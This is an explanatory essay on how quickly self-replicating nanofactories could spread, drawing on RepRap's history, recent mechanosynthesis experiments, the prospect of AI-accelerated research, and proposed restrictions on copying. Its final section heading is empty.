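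Power would be the first limit on such a site. At Phoenix's figure of 200 kilowatts per machine, a one-gigawatt power station could run 5,000 nanofactories if their cooling had a separate power supply. If each machine copied itself in fifteen hours, the owner would go from one machine to 5,000 in about eight days. The site could then make 160 tonnes of products a day, which is a tiny amount compared with world manufacturing but enormous for a secret weapons programme. To grow further, the owner would have to build more power stations or solar collectors.

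Hanson thought self-reproduction could give the first commercial or military power to achieve it a "large and sudden, and hence destabilizing, cost advantage". The size of the advantage would depend on how cheap manufacturing had already become, and its suddenness would depend on the copying time, the leader's head start and the supply of designs that could exploit the lower cost.

The effect of a head start depends heavily on the copying time. Suppose two countries build the same machine a week apart. With a fifteen-hour doubling time, the leader has about 2,400 times as many machines as the follower for as long as both keep doubling, but with a doubling time of a year it has only 1.3% more. Limits on power would quickly shrink the 2,400-fold lead, since the follower would catch up once the leader's growth became linear.

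Yudkowsky explained why nanotechnology might let one group pull away from everyone else, although computing never had. A company that writes better software still buys its chips and electricity from outside, so it can't speed up most of its own supply chain. A nanofactory that builds solar cells and more nanofactories would replace much of that chain, and its owner could reinvest the gains without relying on the rest of the economy. But he added that self-replication would not be enough to take over the world. The owner would also need weapons or means of surveillance, which take so much design work that a week might be far too short.

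Hanson doubted that a group could get far ahead of the rest of the world. In *Dreams of Autarky*, he argued that futurists habitually underestimate how much each part of the economy relies on the rest. Small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but so are groups that trade, and they start from far ahead. An owner who hid a nanofactory would give up the designs, parts and research that outsiders could supply. This is a strong objection to a secret project by a small company, but a weaker one to a project by a large country, which already contains most of the industries and engineers it would need.

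Recent work on automated industry takes seriously the possibility that one country could outgrow the others, even with machines much slower than nanofactories. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* describes an estimate, based on the flows of goods between industries, that an economy with free labour could double about once a year, even under heavy regulation. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* asks whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. At one doubling a year, a country with a quarter of world output would overtake the rest in a little under two years if their output stayed constant. In *The industrial explosion*, growth at this pace comes from full-sized plants run by robots, and atomically precise machines arrive only in the final stage.

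## What do machines that partly copy themselves show?

The closest existing test of self-copying manufacture is RepRap, a 3D printer that makes many of the parts for another printer. It builds objects from thin layers of melted plastic filament. The engineer Adrian Bowyer started the project in 2004, and its members published the plans under a free licence that let anybody make copies and give them away. RepRap therefore met Anissimov's condition that nobody restrict copying.

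RepRap's designers expected the printer to need people's help to copy itself. In *RepRap*, Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) compare the printer to a flower and its owners to bees. The machine makes accurate parts, people put them together, and in return they get a machine that can also make other useful things. Sells's thesis, *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (2009), describes the mechanical design of the first version, Darwin, and suggests that the printer could serve as a low-risk parallel for self-copying in nanotechnology.

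### How much of itself the printer made

Estimates of RepRap's closure vary widely because people counted different things:

| What counts | Share that the printer made |
|---|---|
| All parts of Darwin | 13% |
| Parts of Darwin except nuts, bolts and washers | 48% |
| The same for Mendel, the second version, with plain bearings | 57% |
| "Really important" mechanical parts | almost 90% |
| Weight of Darwin | at most 11% |

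Sells preferred the 48% figure because most of the fasteners were there to make an experimental machine easy to modify, and glue could replace them in a finished product. But this count treats a complete circuit board or motor as one part, which overstates how much of itself the printer makes. The 90% figure, from de Bruijn's *The Viability of Open Design*, leaves out the heated nozzle assembly and the main circuit boards. The share by weight follows from figures in Jones and colleagues' paper. Darwin weighs 14 kg and contains 1.2 litres of printed parts, which would weigh about 1.5 kg if they were solid plastic.

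Builders had to buy the steel rods, drive belts, brass nozzle, heating wire, motors, cables and electronics. Sells expected a redesign to raise the printed share to 67% in about a year, and new print heads for resin, flexible plastic and metal to raise it to 94% about two years after that. RepRap's website later put the share at 70%, and the project planned to print circuits but not chips. Sells accepted that 100% might be impossible, pointing out that most animals can make only about half of the twenty amino acids they need and get the rest from food.

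Darwin took about 100 hours to print a set of its own parts. Vik Olliver, a project member in New Zealand, then spent about 20 hours assembling the copy, which cost about £300. Keeping a printer working could take much longer. A volunteer quoted by Open Source Ecology promised to print a set of 109 Darwin parts, but spent so long trying to get the plastic to feed reliably that another machine had to print them. This resembles Hall's description of early nanofactories as unreliable and in need of skilled attention.

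### The first few thousand printers

The first copy of Darwin made a working part for itself on 29 May 2008. Sells estimated that a full copying cycle took about a week. Weekly doubling from one machine on that day would have produced about two billion machines by early January 2009. Sells estimated that there were over 1,000 Darwins by then, largely because a company was selling kits, and wrote that growth through replication had yet to happen.

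Jones and colleagues estimate that the number of RepRap machines, including related designs, grew from four at the start of 2008 to about 4,500 two and a half years later. The number doubled every three months on average, but growth was already slowing. If there were 1,000 machines in January 2009, the number doubled every six weeks in the first year and every eight months after that. These times are rough because the two estimates cover slightly different sets of machines. De Bruijn gave a doubling time of six months and thought RepRap could overtake the established 3D printing industry.

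Nobody knows how many of the 4,500 machines contained parts from another RepRap. Some did. For example, a Canadian owner sold a printed set of parts to two builders in Toronto for a case of beer. But two companies, Bits From Bytes and MakerBot, were selling machines with laser-cut parts. These machines could print parts for a RepRap but not a significant share of their own. Even a contributor to the RepRap project redesigned Darwin's printed parts for a laser cutter to make them cheaper.

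The need for human labour did not by itself prevent exponential growth, because each new owner could assemble a machine, and so the supply of labour could grow with the number of printers. But every copy needed another person willing to spend days building a printer and able to make it work.

### Why owners bought factory-made printers

Hackaday's *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2016) reported that only "an infinitesimal percentage" of RepRap owners printed other printers. Mass-produced machines based on the design were much cheaper than home-made ones.

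An example in Sells's thesis helps to explain why. A moulding machine makes 10,000 combs an hour, while a self-copying machine makes one comb and one copy of itself a day. If parts and labour for the self-copying machines are free, they overtake the moulding machine's daily output after 18 days. If copying takes a week, they need 18 weeks, by which time the moulding machine has made 30 million combs. Its owner can use the income to buy a second one, so factories can also grow exponentially if their owners reinvest the profits.

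China exported about 535,000 3D printers in 2017 and 5.03 million in 2025, most of them desktop machines, according to *Asia AM Watch*, a column on a trade news site. Exports therefore doubled about every two and a half years. In the first ten months of 2026, China exported 6.81 million, 95% more than in the same period of 2025, according to 央视网's *85.9%、681万台，出口量质齐升！3D打印产业“加速跑”开辟应用新空间* (2026). 央视财经's *出口暴涨116.6%！国产“新顶流” 全球爆单* (2026) reports that a single factory in Shenzhen now makes more than 100,000 printers a month. At that rate, the factory matches the whole RepRap population of 2010 in less than a day and a half.

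The printers have still spread gradually. If their number had kept doubling every six months after 2010, there would have been about 74 million by mid-2017. Even in 2025, the United States imported about 1.95 million printers from China, or about one for every 70 households, and some went to schools and businesses.

The Chinese financial news service 财联社's *国产消费级3D打印，拿下全球9成份额* (2026) names falling prices as the most direct cause of the boom in consumer 3D printing. One manufacturer's best-selling model costs 1,899 yuan, or about $270. Printers have also become easier to use, with automatic levelling and fault detection, and one online library offers nearly three million designs. CONTEXT's *Quarterly Global Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Surge* (2026) found that shipments of printers costing under $2,500 rose by 39% in the first quarter of 2026, while revenue from them rose by 54%. Revenue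 per printer was therefore about 11% higher than a year earlier, so these improvements probably matter more than price for the latest growth.

Print farms, which run many printers at once to make goods for sale, have a commercial reason to expand quickly. 财联社 reports an estimate that Chinese farms have about 300,000 consumer printers. Even at Darwin's speed, these could print 300,000 sets of printer parts in about four days. Yet when orders exceed their capacity, the farms buy more machines. If they printed the plastic parts themselves, they would still need to get motors and electronics and assemble the machines.

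RepRap nevertheless had a large effect. Douglas and Bertasius (2024), in *Can You 3D Print a 3D Printer?*, call it the catalyst for the growth of low-cost 3D printing. People copied and improved its designs over the internet, and companies turned them into products. This also overcame a barrier that Lipson and Kurman (2010) had described in *Factory @ Home*. Few companies invested in home manufacturing machines because few people owned one, and few people wanted one because few companies invested. A machine that copied itself might have spread without company investment, but in practice companies invested first.

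### Robots that build robots

Some machines do the opposite of RepRap and assemble copies from parts that others have made. Jones and colleagues describe a robot from 2003 that could assemble a copy of itself from ready-made subsystems in 135 seconds. If every copy had done the same, 28 doublings would have taken 63 minutes. But somebody would first have had to make more than 200 million sets of subsystems, so we can infer almost nothing from the copying time about how fast such robots could spread.

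Industrial robots come closer to doing both jobs. Freitas and Merkle describe a nearly unmanned Fanuc factory in Japan that uses robot arms to make robot arms. Most buyers use the robot arms for other work, such as welding cars, so few new arms help make more arms. The six-year doubling time of the world's robot population therefore depends as much on how many robots customers order as on how fast the factories work.

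Freitas and Merkle give two reasons why conventional manufacturers have not pursued self-replication. Manufacturers exaggerate how difficult it is, and they believe, correctly in Freitas and Merkle's view, that making large objects doesn't require enormous numbers of machines working in parallel. A car plant can be useful with a few hundred robots, but a nanofactory needs more than 10¹⁷ fabricators to make anything quickly. Nanofactory developers would therefore have a much stronger reason to make copying work than printer or robot companies have had.

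### Microbes and crops

Living things make all their own parts and need nobody to assemble them. If a bacterium weighing a trillionth of a gram doubled every twenty minutes, its descendants would weigh about as much as the Earth after 44 hours. Real populations stop growing long before that because they run out of food or space, or are poisoned by their own waste.

Crops are a better comparison for a machine that people own. Suppose each grain of wheat yields thirty more. After about ten harvests, one grain could supply enough seed to sow the world's roughly 220 million hectares of wheat, which takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ grains at 150 kg a hectare. But the area of wheat doesn't grow thirtyfold every year, because people eat most of the grain and farmers plant only as much as they have land and buyers for. Many farmers also buy fresh seed despite having plenty of their own, because commercial seed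 can yield more.

Jones and colleagues drew a different lesson from biology, that a machine would spread better if it relied on people than if it were designed to be self-sufficient. Almost every species depends on others, and microbes that can live on minerals alone are rare. This is a good argument for accepting some outside parts when they are cheap and plentiful. It is weaker for motors and chips, because their supply grows only when somebody builds more factories.

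### The last few per cent

Defenders of a fast take-off can reply that RepRap never came close to making enough of its own parts for their argument to apply. The share of its parts that it could print rose from 48% to 70%, if the two counts are comparable, but home copying did not become common. RepRap's history doesn't show whether self-copying matters little or matters only when a machine can make almost all of its own parts.

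In the debate with selenite0, Phoenix predicted that people would misread this kind of evidence. Phoenix expected the last 1% of closure to matter most, but people who had watched the earlier advances would assume that change couldn't happen any faster.

The economics would change once a machine could copy itself completely. Even at 94% closure, a RepRap owner would have to buy motors and electronics and assemble the machine by hand. A nanofactory with complete closure and no assembly labour would need only electricity and feedstock, which would cost at most about $435 per copy on the figures from Phoenix and Freitas. A specialised factory would have to pay for similar inputs, so it would lose much of its cost advantage over a home-built printer.

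Owners might still prefer to buy nanofactories rather than copy their own, because competition could push the price close to the cost of the inputs, as it has made printers cheap. But manufacturers could use nanofactories to expand production, doubling it in fifteen hours if Phoenix's estimate were right and they had enough power. The printer market is therefore better evidence about who would make nanofactories than about how quickly they could make them.

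Only living things copy themselves with complete closure and no assembly labour, and they offer some support to both sides. Household nanofactories might spread like wheat, at a pace that depends on what people want and where they have room. Machines that a government or company kept on one site would multiply more like bacteria in a tank, where growth can stay exponential until supplies run short.

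## How close is the technology, and could AI speed it up?

The copying times in the designs by Phoenix and Drexler assume a working fabricator, and nobody has built one. The closest work comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that hopes to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing. Freitas and Merkle co-authored its papers. Since December 2025 the company's researchers have shown that they can pull chosen atoms off a silicon surface and add carbon to it two atoms at a time.

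### Building with a microscope

The researchers use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a probe very close to a surface and measures the tiny current that flows across the gap. Physicists have moved single atoms with such microscopes since 1990, but the probe has always been a weak point because its tip usually ends in an unknown arrangement of atoms, which changes when it touches anything. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026) reviews two decades of this work by the physicist Philip Moriarty's group at Nottingham. The group once deposited five copper atoms in a row from a metal tip, but they call this the exception. More often, the tip released one atom and then a whole cluster.

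*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a microscope in which the sharp tip and the flat surface swap places. The probe is a silicon chip with a flat, clean crystal face at its end, and the sharp tips are molecules standing on the surface below. Each molecule has three legs, a rigid cage, and a head of two carbon atoms capped with iodine. When the chip passes over a molecule, the molecule images the chip's face, so the operator can see exactly where every atom is.

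To start a reaction, the operator raises the voltage until the iodine comes off, leaving the carbon reactive, and then sets the voltage to zero. The chip and the molecule move together and then apart, and the operator takes a new image. If nothing has changed, the next approach goes 50 picometres deeper, less than half the distance between the two carbon atoms. In 27 of 28 trials, the molecule removed the hydrogen atom the operator had chosen.

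*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes the next step, adding atoms. The team covered the silicon with hydrogen, removed two hydrogen atoms to make a reactive site, and pressed a molecule against it. Two carbon atoms moved from the molecule to the silicon in 184 of 197 attempts. By repeating this with fresh molecules, the team drew an X out of nine pairs of carbon atoms.

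They also added a second pair to one already in place, making a four-carbon chain that nobody had reported before. This matters because a factory has to build upwards as well as across a surface. Making two of these chains side by side takes four transfers, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%, so all four work at the first attempt about 70% of the time.

The result depends heavily on the surface and the tool. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), the same molecule deposited carbon on bare silicon in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the other attempts, it pulled out a silicon atom instead. Withdrawing the molecule strains several bonds, and the outcome depends on which one breaks. The team calculated that the bond between the carbon pair and the germanium atom in the cage is less than 1% stronger than the new bond between carbon and silicon.

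The team then built a molecule with shorter legs and replaced the germanium with a carbon atom, which grips the pair more tightly. This molecule removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. A hundred of these were at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, while the carbon transfers had all been at 4 kelvin. The team also used the molecule to cut an L shape about ten atoms in size. The company keeps the underlying data as its intellectual property but considers requests from academics.

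### The distance to a fabricator

Of the 351 carbon transfers that Cowie and colleagues counted, 24 failed. The table compares their results with what the nanofactory designs need.

| | Laboratory, 2026 | Nanofactory designs |
|---|---|---|
| Failed placements | 1 in 15 | about 1 in a billion, for Merkle's assembler |
| Largest carbon structure | 18 atoms | up to 1.4 billion atoms in one of Phoenix's blocks |
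| Tools working at once | 1 | more than 10¹⁷ |
| Transfers per tool | 1, then the operator moves to a new molecule | many, with recharging |
| Temperature | 4 K | about 273 K, where the ice in Phoenix's coolant melts |

Speed is harder to compare, because Cowie and colleagues report success rates but not times. If each transfer took ten minutes, including the images, one tool would need about 13,000 years to build one of Phoenix's blocks, whereas Phoenix allowed three hours. Drexler's targets are higher still. According to GiveWell's 2015 review, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, they include more than a million operations per second for each device and production systems that double in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours).

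Even the perfect record for removing silicon is too short to establish reliability on this scale. After 163 successes and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 50. Showing by counting that it was below one in 25 million, Phoenix's upper limit for Merkle's assembler, would require about 75 million attempts without a failure. At one a minute, that would take more than 140 years. Developers would therefore need many tools working in parallel just to find out whether the tools were reliable enough.

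A microscope operator can tolerate a poor success rate by checking every step. Blue and colleagues, for example, noticed a stray silicon atom that one step had left behind and removed it with another molecule. A factory with 10¹⁷ fabricators could not take an image after every placement.

The failure rate could fall in large jumps. Switching from bare silicon to prepared sites on a hydrogen-covered surface cut it from 46% to 7%. Reaching one in a billion would take nine or ten more improvements of the same size. The failure rate is a more useful measure of progress than the number of atoms placed, because a process that reliably placed a thousand atoms could probably place a million.

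### Would rigid machines work at room temperature?

The physicist Richard Jones has long argued that rigid machinery is the wrong model for the nanoscale. Heat keeps small parts shaking and surfaces stick together, so gears and bearings lose many of the advantages they have at larger sizes. Living cells work in these conditions, and even exploit them, by using flexible molecules that drift into place and assemble themselves. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022), which is optimistic about nanofactories, concedes that ordinary rigid materials become floppy at this scale and that even diamond would be "rubbery but serviceable".

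How stiff a tool must be is a matter of arithmetic. If a tool behaves like a spring of stiffness *k*, heat makes it stray from its intended position by a typical distance of

x = √(k_B × T / k)

where *T* is the temperature and *k_B* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. GiveWell gives the precision Drexler wanted as about 0.1 nanometres. At room temperature, a tool with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre strays by 0.2 nanometres, which is too much. At 10 newtons per metre it strays by only 0.02.

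An occasional larger shake would still cause an error. At a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the tool is more than 0.1 nanometres out of place in a given direction about one time in a million, and at 20 newtons per metre, about one time in 270 billion. Doubling the stiffness therefore takes the tool from a thousand times too unreliable for Merkle's assembler to much more reliable than it needs to be, at least as far as shaking is concerned. This is why Drexler's designs rely on diamond and similar solids, and why Jones's objection is much stronger against designs that use softer materials.

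The recent experiments don't settle the matter, because a tool at 4 kelvin shakes almost nine times less than the same tool at room temperature. But they show that atoms can move after somebody has placed or removed their neighbours. Alonso Perez and colleagues tried hundreds of times to tilt a single pair of silicon atoms, but in the surface's normal pattern a neighbouring pair always tilted too. When Blue and colleagues removed silicon atoms from two adjacent rows, the remaining atoms joined up across the gap. Designers would have to choose structures that stay as they are, and some do. The carbon pairs that Cowie and colleagues placed on hydrogen-covered silicon were unchanged after days or weeks in the cold.

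### Moriarty's objection

Moriarty's criticism was about the missing first steps, as Jones described in his Soft Machines blog post *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* Freitas had proposed growing a tiny diamond pyramid around a tool molecule so the microscope would have something to hold. Moriarty, who knew how crystals grow on surfaces, thought the diamond would probably not form a pyramid.

Phoenix replied that a broken microscope tip could bond to the molecule and pluck it off the surface. Moriarty answered that Freitas himself considered this an inferior tool, because nobody could properly control its position, angle or stiffness, which made it of little use for placing single atoms. Jones observed that whenever a proposal failed in such exchanges, its supporters said they would try something else, but every system they discarded took them further from a machine that could make anything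 chemistry allows.

In this case, a different approach worked. The CBN molecules stand on their own legs, so they don't need a handle, and heating the silicon chip to 1,200 °C for a few minutes gives it a flat face. But it took about twenty years and a change of material. Moriarty's group started a project on diamond in 2008 and switched to silicon after about a year because it could not get clear images of the diamond surface. Carbon chains on silicon are a step towards the diamond-like solids in nanofactory designs, but they are very different from a block of diamond.

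GiveWell found no scientific consensus on whether the technology is possible even in principle. It reports that the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but concluded that nobody could yet predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and had seen no evidence that the machines were possible. Most of the people GiveWell interviewed thought some form of the technology was plausible.

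Their timelines differed more. Drexler and Phoenix told GiveWell that a version powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Moriarty, Jones and the bioengineer Adam Marblestone expected it to take longer. That decade has passed and nobody has a fabricator, which counts against the shorter forecast, although researchers never reached the agreement it depended on.

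### Starting from proteins and DNA

Drexler, Jones and Marblestone all preferred to start from biology, which already has a machine that builds molecules to order. A human ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins about two amino acids a second, according to Works in Progress. Laboratory equipment takes two and a half minutes to add each one, so the ribosome is about 300 times faster. An amino acid in a protein averages about sixteen atoms, so a ribosome adds around 30 atoms a second. That is thousands of times faster than any plausible rate for the microscope, but about 4,000 times slower than one of Phoenix's fabricators.

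Ribosomes also make many mistakes. Textbook estimates range from one wrong amino acid in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Cells survive because they constantly destroy and replace faulty proteins, so they need far less accuracy than Merkle's assembler. This supports Jones's view that a practical nanoscale factory might look more like a cell than a car plant. Such a factory would probably have to work in water and might never make diamond.

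Drexler planned to use soft machines to build harder ones. GiveWell describes the concept for an early version, a printer made of biological molecules. It would move in steps of about a nanometre and expose chosen spots on a surface so that building blocks in the surrounding liquid could attach. The printer would be too flexible to position small molecules. To improve its precision tenfold, from one nanometre to 0.1, engineers would have to make it a hundred times stiffer, because its shaking falls only with the square root of its stiffness. Jones doubted that anybody could get from soft machines to hard ones, and nobody has yet shown how.

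Researchers can at least make the parts. They fold DNA into three-dimensional shapes and design proteins not found in nature. AI has contributed a great deal to this work. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker. Hassabis and Jumper won for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape, and Baker won for designing new proteins by computer. Testing a new protein is also quick compared with microscope work, because bacteria can make billions of copies overnight. AI is therefore likely to speed up the biological route first, even if that route leads to a different kind of machine.

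### What AI could speed up

Hall expected capable AI to exist before nanofactories, and it could help design the factories as well as their products. If AI cut the design time for each machine in Zeno's Factory from six months to a week, the twelve years of design work would shrink to less than six months, provided the designs worked when built.

Simulation can answer part of that question in advance. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the bond that must break for carbon to transfer is slightly stronger (5.200 electronvolts) than the bond that must survive (5.139). On those numbers alone, most transfers should fail, but in experiments more than 90% succeeded. A more detailed simulation of the whole movement reproduced the transfer, but only the experiment showed how often it worked. AI could make detailed simulations like this faster and more accurate, and so rule out many bad tools before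 chemists spend months making them.

AI is already helping to run the microscopes. Alonso Perez and colleagues describe several uses of reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. One system learned to pull molecules out of a layer one by one, and another learned to move single silver atoms. Other groups have used machine learning to recondition damaged tips automatically. The Nottingham group is now training a system on forces, currents and energy losses as it moves caesium atoms. The group hopes to make the work more efficient and to learn more about the physics.

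The same review discusses how close AI control and error correction could bring the field to Drexler's nanofactory. In the group's view, the software would have to recognise what it was looking at and decide what to do next, as well as make skilled movements. Coping with irregular tips would be particularly difficult. The CBN method avoids much of this problem because the molecules are nearly identical and the chip has a known crystal face, which should also make the method easier to automate.

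Automation would allow far more experiments. A thousand microscopes, each making one transfer a minute without a human operator, could complete the 75 million attempts in 52 days. Somebody would first have to build the microscopes, keep them close to absolute zero, and supply them with chips and molecules. Preparation also takes time. Barrera and colleagues heat each silicon sample for several hours in a vacuum, anneal it, let it cool for at least twenty minutes, and let the molecule source settle for at least half an hour. AI might find a quicker procedure, but the samples would still need time to cool.

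How much AI could shorten the whole programme depends on how much of the time goes on experiments. If a nanofactory is thirty years away at today's pace and experiments account for 80% of that time, the programme would still take 24 years even if AI made all the other work instantaneous. To finish in three years, AI would also have to make the experiments eight times faster, through better choices, more equipment or both.

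Drexler and Jones disagreed about this too. Drexler told GiveWell that progress had stalled because researchers could not agree on whether the technology was feasible or how to reach it. Jones thought progress was slow mainly because the science was hard. If Drexler is right, AI could speed things up greatly by working out a convincing design. The CBN results offer some support for both views. Once a company had settled on a method, it went from removing single hydrogen atoms to building an 18-atom carbon pattern in papers published over about five months. But the first of those papers has sixty authors and follows years of work on chips, microscopes and molecules, and a design study could not have replaced most of that work.

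### If robot factories come first

AI could remove the shortage of equipment by running the factories that make it. *The industrial explosion*, a research note that Davidson and Hadshar describe as rough, puts nanotechnology last in a sequence of three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold through better workers, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs. Robots then take over the physical work, including building more robots. Finally, because smaller machines can generally copy themselves faster, manufacturers have a reason to keep shrinking them down to the nanoscale.

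Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the robot population would at first double in about a year. American manufacturers' annual output is worth about half as much as their buildings and machinery, so if all of it were new factories and machines, the stock would double in two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could make the factories two to four times more productive. In an appendix, they give a more cautious initial doubling time of a few years.

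They then expect growth to accelerate as production becomes cheaper. By comparison with other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the first doubling takes *T* years and the doubling time halves after every *n* doublings, the whole acceleration takes a little under

2 × n × T

years. With a one-year start and three doublings at each speed, robots would be doubling every week after about six years. With a three-year start and five doublings at each speed, it would take about thirty years. The formula leaves out shortages of energy and materials. Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as the fastest doubling time that robots could reach, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

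The order of the stages is uncertain. Davidson and Hadshar allow that AI might develop advanced nanotechnology quickly, before any industrial explosion. They also point out that some technologies may have to wait for the physical infrastructure needed for experiments. Mechanosynthesis looks like one of these, because proving that a fabricator was reliable would take many parallel tests. The biological route needs less equipment, so it has a better chance of arriving before the robots.

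A robot stage would make the arrival of nanofactories less abrupt. The latest doubling of the world's robots took about 3,500 times as long as the fifteen hours in Anissimov's example. If robots were already doubling every week, a nanofactory would copy itself only eleven times faster. Manufactured goods would already be cheap, and an early nanofactory would have to compete with much better factories than today's. A slow, unreliable one might be worth copying now but not then, so its owners might keep it in the laboratory for longer.

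Once a good nanofactory existed, though, robots could help it spread faster by laying solar collectors, connecting gas supplies and making whatever chips the nanofactories could not. If robots had already built enough power stations to spare 1,000 gigawatts instead of 100, Phoenix's machines could keep doubling until there were five million of them and then add ten million a day. They would reach 200 million in about five weeks instead of seven months.

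## What would restrictions on copying change?

All the growth rates so far assume that anyone who owns a nanofactory may copy it. The fourth premise of Anissimov's forecast is that nobody seriously restricts self-replication. Writers on nanotechnology have proposed many restrictions to prevent different things, and some would not slow the spread of nanofactories at all.

The narrowest proposal is a ban on gray goo, meaning machines that could forage and multiply outdoors. Freitas's 2006 essay *Molecular Manufacturing* recommends this ban and would regulate everything else according to its risk. It quotes a 2004 paper in which Phoenix and Drexler also wanted to prohibit "anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine". But a nanofactory that copied itself on a workbench from bottled gas would not break this ban, so a hard take-off could still happen as Anissimov described.

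### Approved designs only

Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, proposed controlling what nanofactories make. Each machine would need permission from a central controller before building anything, and would reject any design without a cryptographic signature from the central library. The machine could also require a permanent connection, report attempts to open it, and disable itself for good if somebody disconnected it. If engineers found a security flaw in one model, the controller could shut down every machine of that type.

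Inventors could still work freely within limits. Phoenix and Treder suggested letting them design with blocks 1,000 atoms on a side, each big enough to hold a tiny motor or a computer. If none of the blocks contained tools for mechanosynthesis, no arrangement of them could make a new kind of nanofactory. Software could approve many of these designs, and people would review the riskier ones.

However, Phoenix and Treder wanted the nanofactory on the approved list "for unlimited copying". A restricted machine would build only restricted copies, so they saw no danger in having more of them. Their plan therefore would not change Anissimov's figure of eighteen days.

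The controller could use the same locks to stop copying by removing the nanofactory from the library, or to slow it by issuing a fixed number of permits a day. The growth rate would then depend on the controller's policy, which could change overnight.

### Machines that cannot build nanofactories

Hall expected industrial plants to build household machines that could not make nanofactories, and Freitas expected sellers to forbid copying. In both cases, the number of nanofactories would grow only as fast as the plants could make them. At 100,000 a day, the plants would take about five and a half years to make 200 million.

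That pace would be a choice, because the plants could use self-copying nanofactories too. If a machine takes fifteen hours to copy itself, 62,500 machines can make 100,000 a day. A licensed company could grow from one machine to 62,500 in ten days, and would need about ten gigawatts to run and cool them. If its licence allowed a million machines a day, and it could get ten times the power, it would reach 200 million in less than seven months.

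A compromise would let each licensed machine make a fixed number of copies that could not copy themselves. With an allowance of *k* copies, the total could be at most (1 + *k*) times the number that the plants make. If plants made 100,000 machines a day and each made ten copies, the total would grow by 1.1 million a day and reach 200 million in about six months instead of five and a half years.

If a machine is allowed to make ten copies of itself, the copies must not inherit that allowance. If every copy could also make ten, a single machine would have 111 million descendants after eight generations, which would take at most fifty days.

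### Withholding instructions, parts or fuel

A software lock prevents a nanofactory from copying itself only while the lock is intact. If the machine also lacks something it needs to make a copy, it cannot copy itself even if its owner breaks the lock.

A constructor might not store its own instructions. In the "broadcast architecture", which Freitas and Merkle trace to Drexler's *Nanosystems*, one central computer sends instructions to many simple constructors. Similarly, a cell's nucleus sends RNA copies of its genetic instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes. Broadcasting makes each constructor smaller and lets the operator switch all of them to a new product at once. The constructors also stop when the signal stops. With a fifteen-hour doubling time, though, their number would triple if the operator took a day to react.

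The instructions would have to be encrypted, because otherwise anyone with a transmitter could replace the operator. A thief who copied both the instructions and the key could still set up a second transmitter.

A machine might instead need parts it cannot make. Freitas and Merkle describe "exponential assembly", in which tiny robot arms on two facing surfaces build more arms, doubling their number each round. The arms need outside power, control signals, and parts made by lithography, the process that prints computer chips. If somebody supplies parts for a million arms, growth stops after twenty doublings.

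Yudkowsky's nanoblocks would take this further, because home machines that only joined blocks would contain no fabricators. Someone might still get one to assemble another block-joining machine, but every copy would use up blocks from the plant. The supply of blocks would limit both the number of machines and the goods they could make, whereas withholding one essential part limits only the number of machines.

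The Foresight Guidelines, a voluntary code whose drafters included Drexler, Freitas and Merkle, combine several of these limits. Freitas and Merkle reproduce a version that recommends making replicating machines depend on a single artificial fuel, or on "vitamins" that don't exist in nature. It also recommends encrypting the blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it, keeping records of what each machine makes, and programming machines to stop working on a set date.

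These measures work better against accidents than against owners who want more machines. A machine that needed a vitamin not found in nature couldn't multiply in a forest, but a chemist who knew the vitamin's formula might be able to make it. An expiry date would hardly slow copying unless it came very early, because a machine that lasted thirty days could make 48 copies first. It would be more useful for ending growth, because if the authorities stopped renewing the machines, all of them would stop within a month.

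Licensing ordinary feedstock would be weaker still, because the same gas is used to make both chairs and nanofactories. Freitas's household machine makes 4,400 kg of goods a year, and the same feedstock could instead make more than 400 copies of Phoenix's factory. A ration small enough to prevent copying would leave the household with almost no goods. Carbon is also hard to control. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, contrasts it with fissile material for nuclear weapons, which governments can partly control because it is scarce.

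The table compares how fast the number of nanofactories could grow under different rules, assuming a fifteen-hour copying time and enough power and buyers.

| Rule | Time to reach 200 million |
|---|---|
| Ban on free-living machines only | 18 days |
| Approved designs, including the nanofactory | 18 days |
| Plants make 100,000 a day, and each machine may make ten copies that cannot copy | 6 months |
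| Plants make 100,000 a day, and no other copying | 5.5 years |
| Each copy needs a vitamin, and the supplier stops after ten million doses | never; growth stops at ten million |

### Plenty of goods from few factories

Limiting the number of nanofactories would not necessarily limit the supply of goods. If the world could spare only 100 gigawatts for nanofactories and their cooling, 300,000 machines running at full speed would produce as many goods as 200 million machines sharing the same power. Licensed plants making 100,000 machines a day could supply the 300,000 in three days.

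As long as power is scarce, a ban on home copying would barely reduce world output. It would affect who owned the machines, what the owners charged and which products they agreed to make. The number of machines would start to limit output only once there was enough power to run them all.

The Foresight Guidelines make a similar distinction. They would leave access to most products unrestricted but try to limit the technology for developing molecular manufacturing to "responsible actors" who have accepted the guidelines.

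### One machine outside the system

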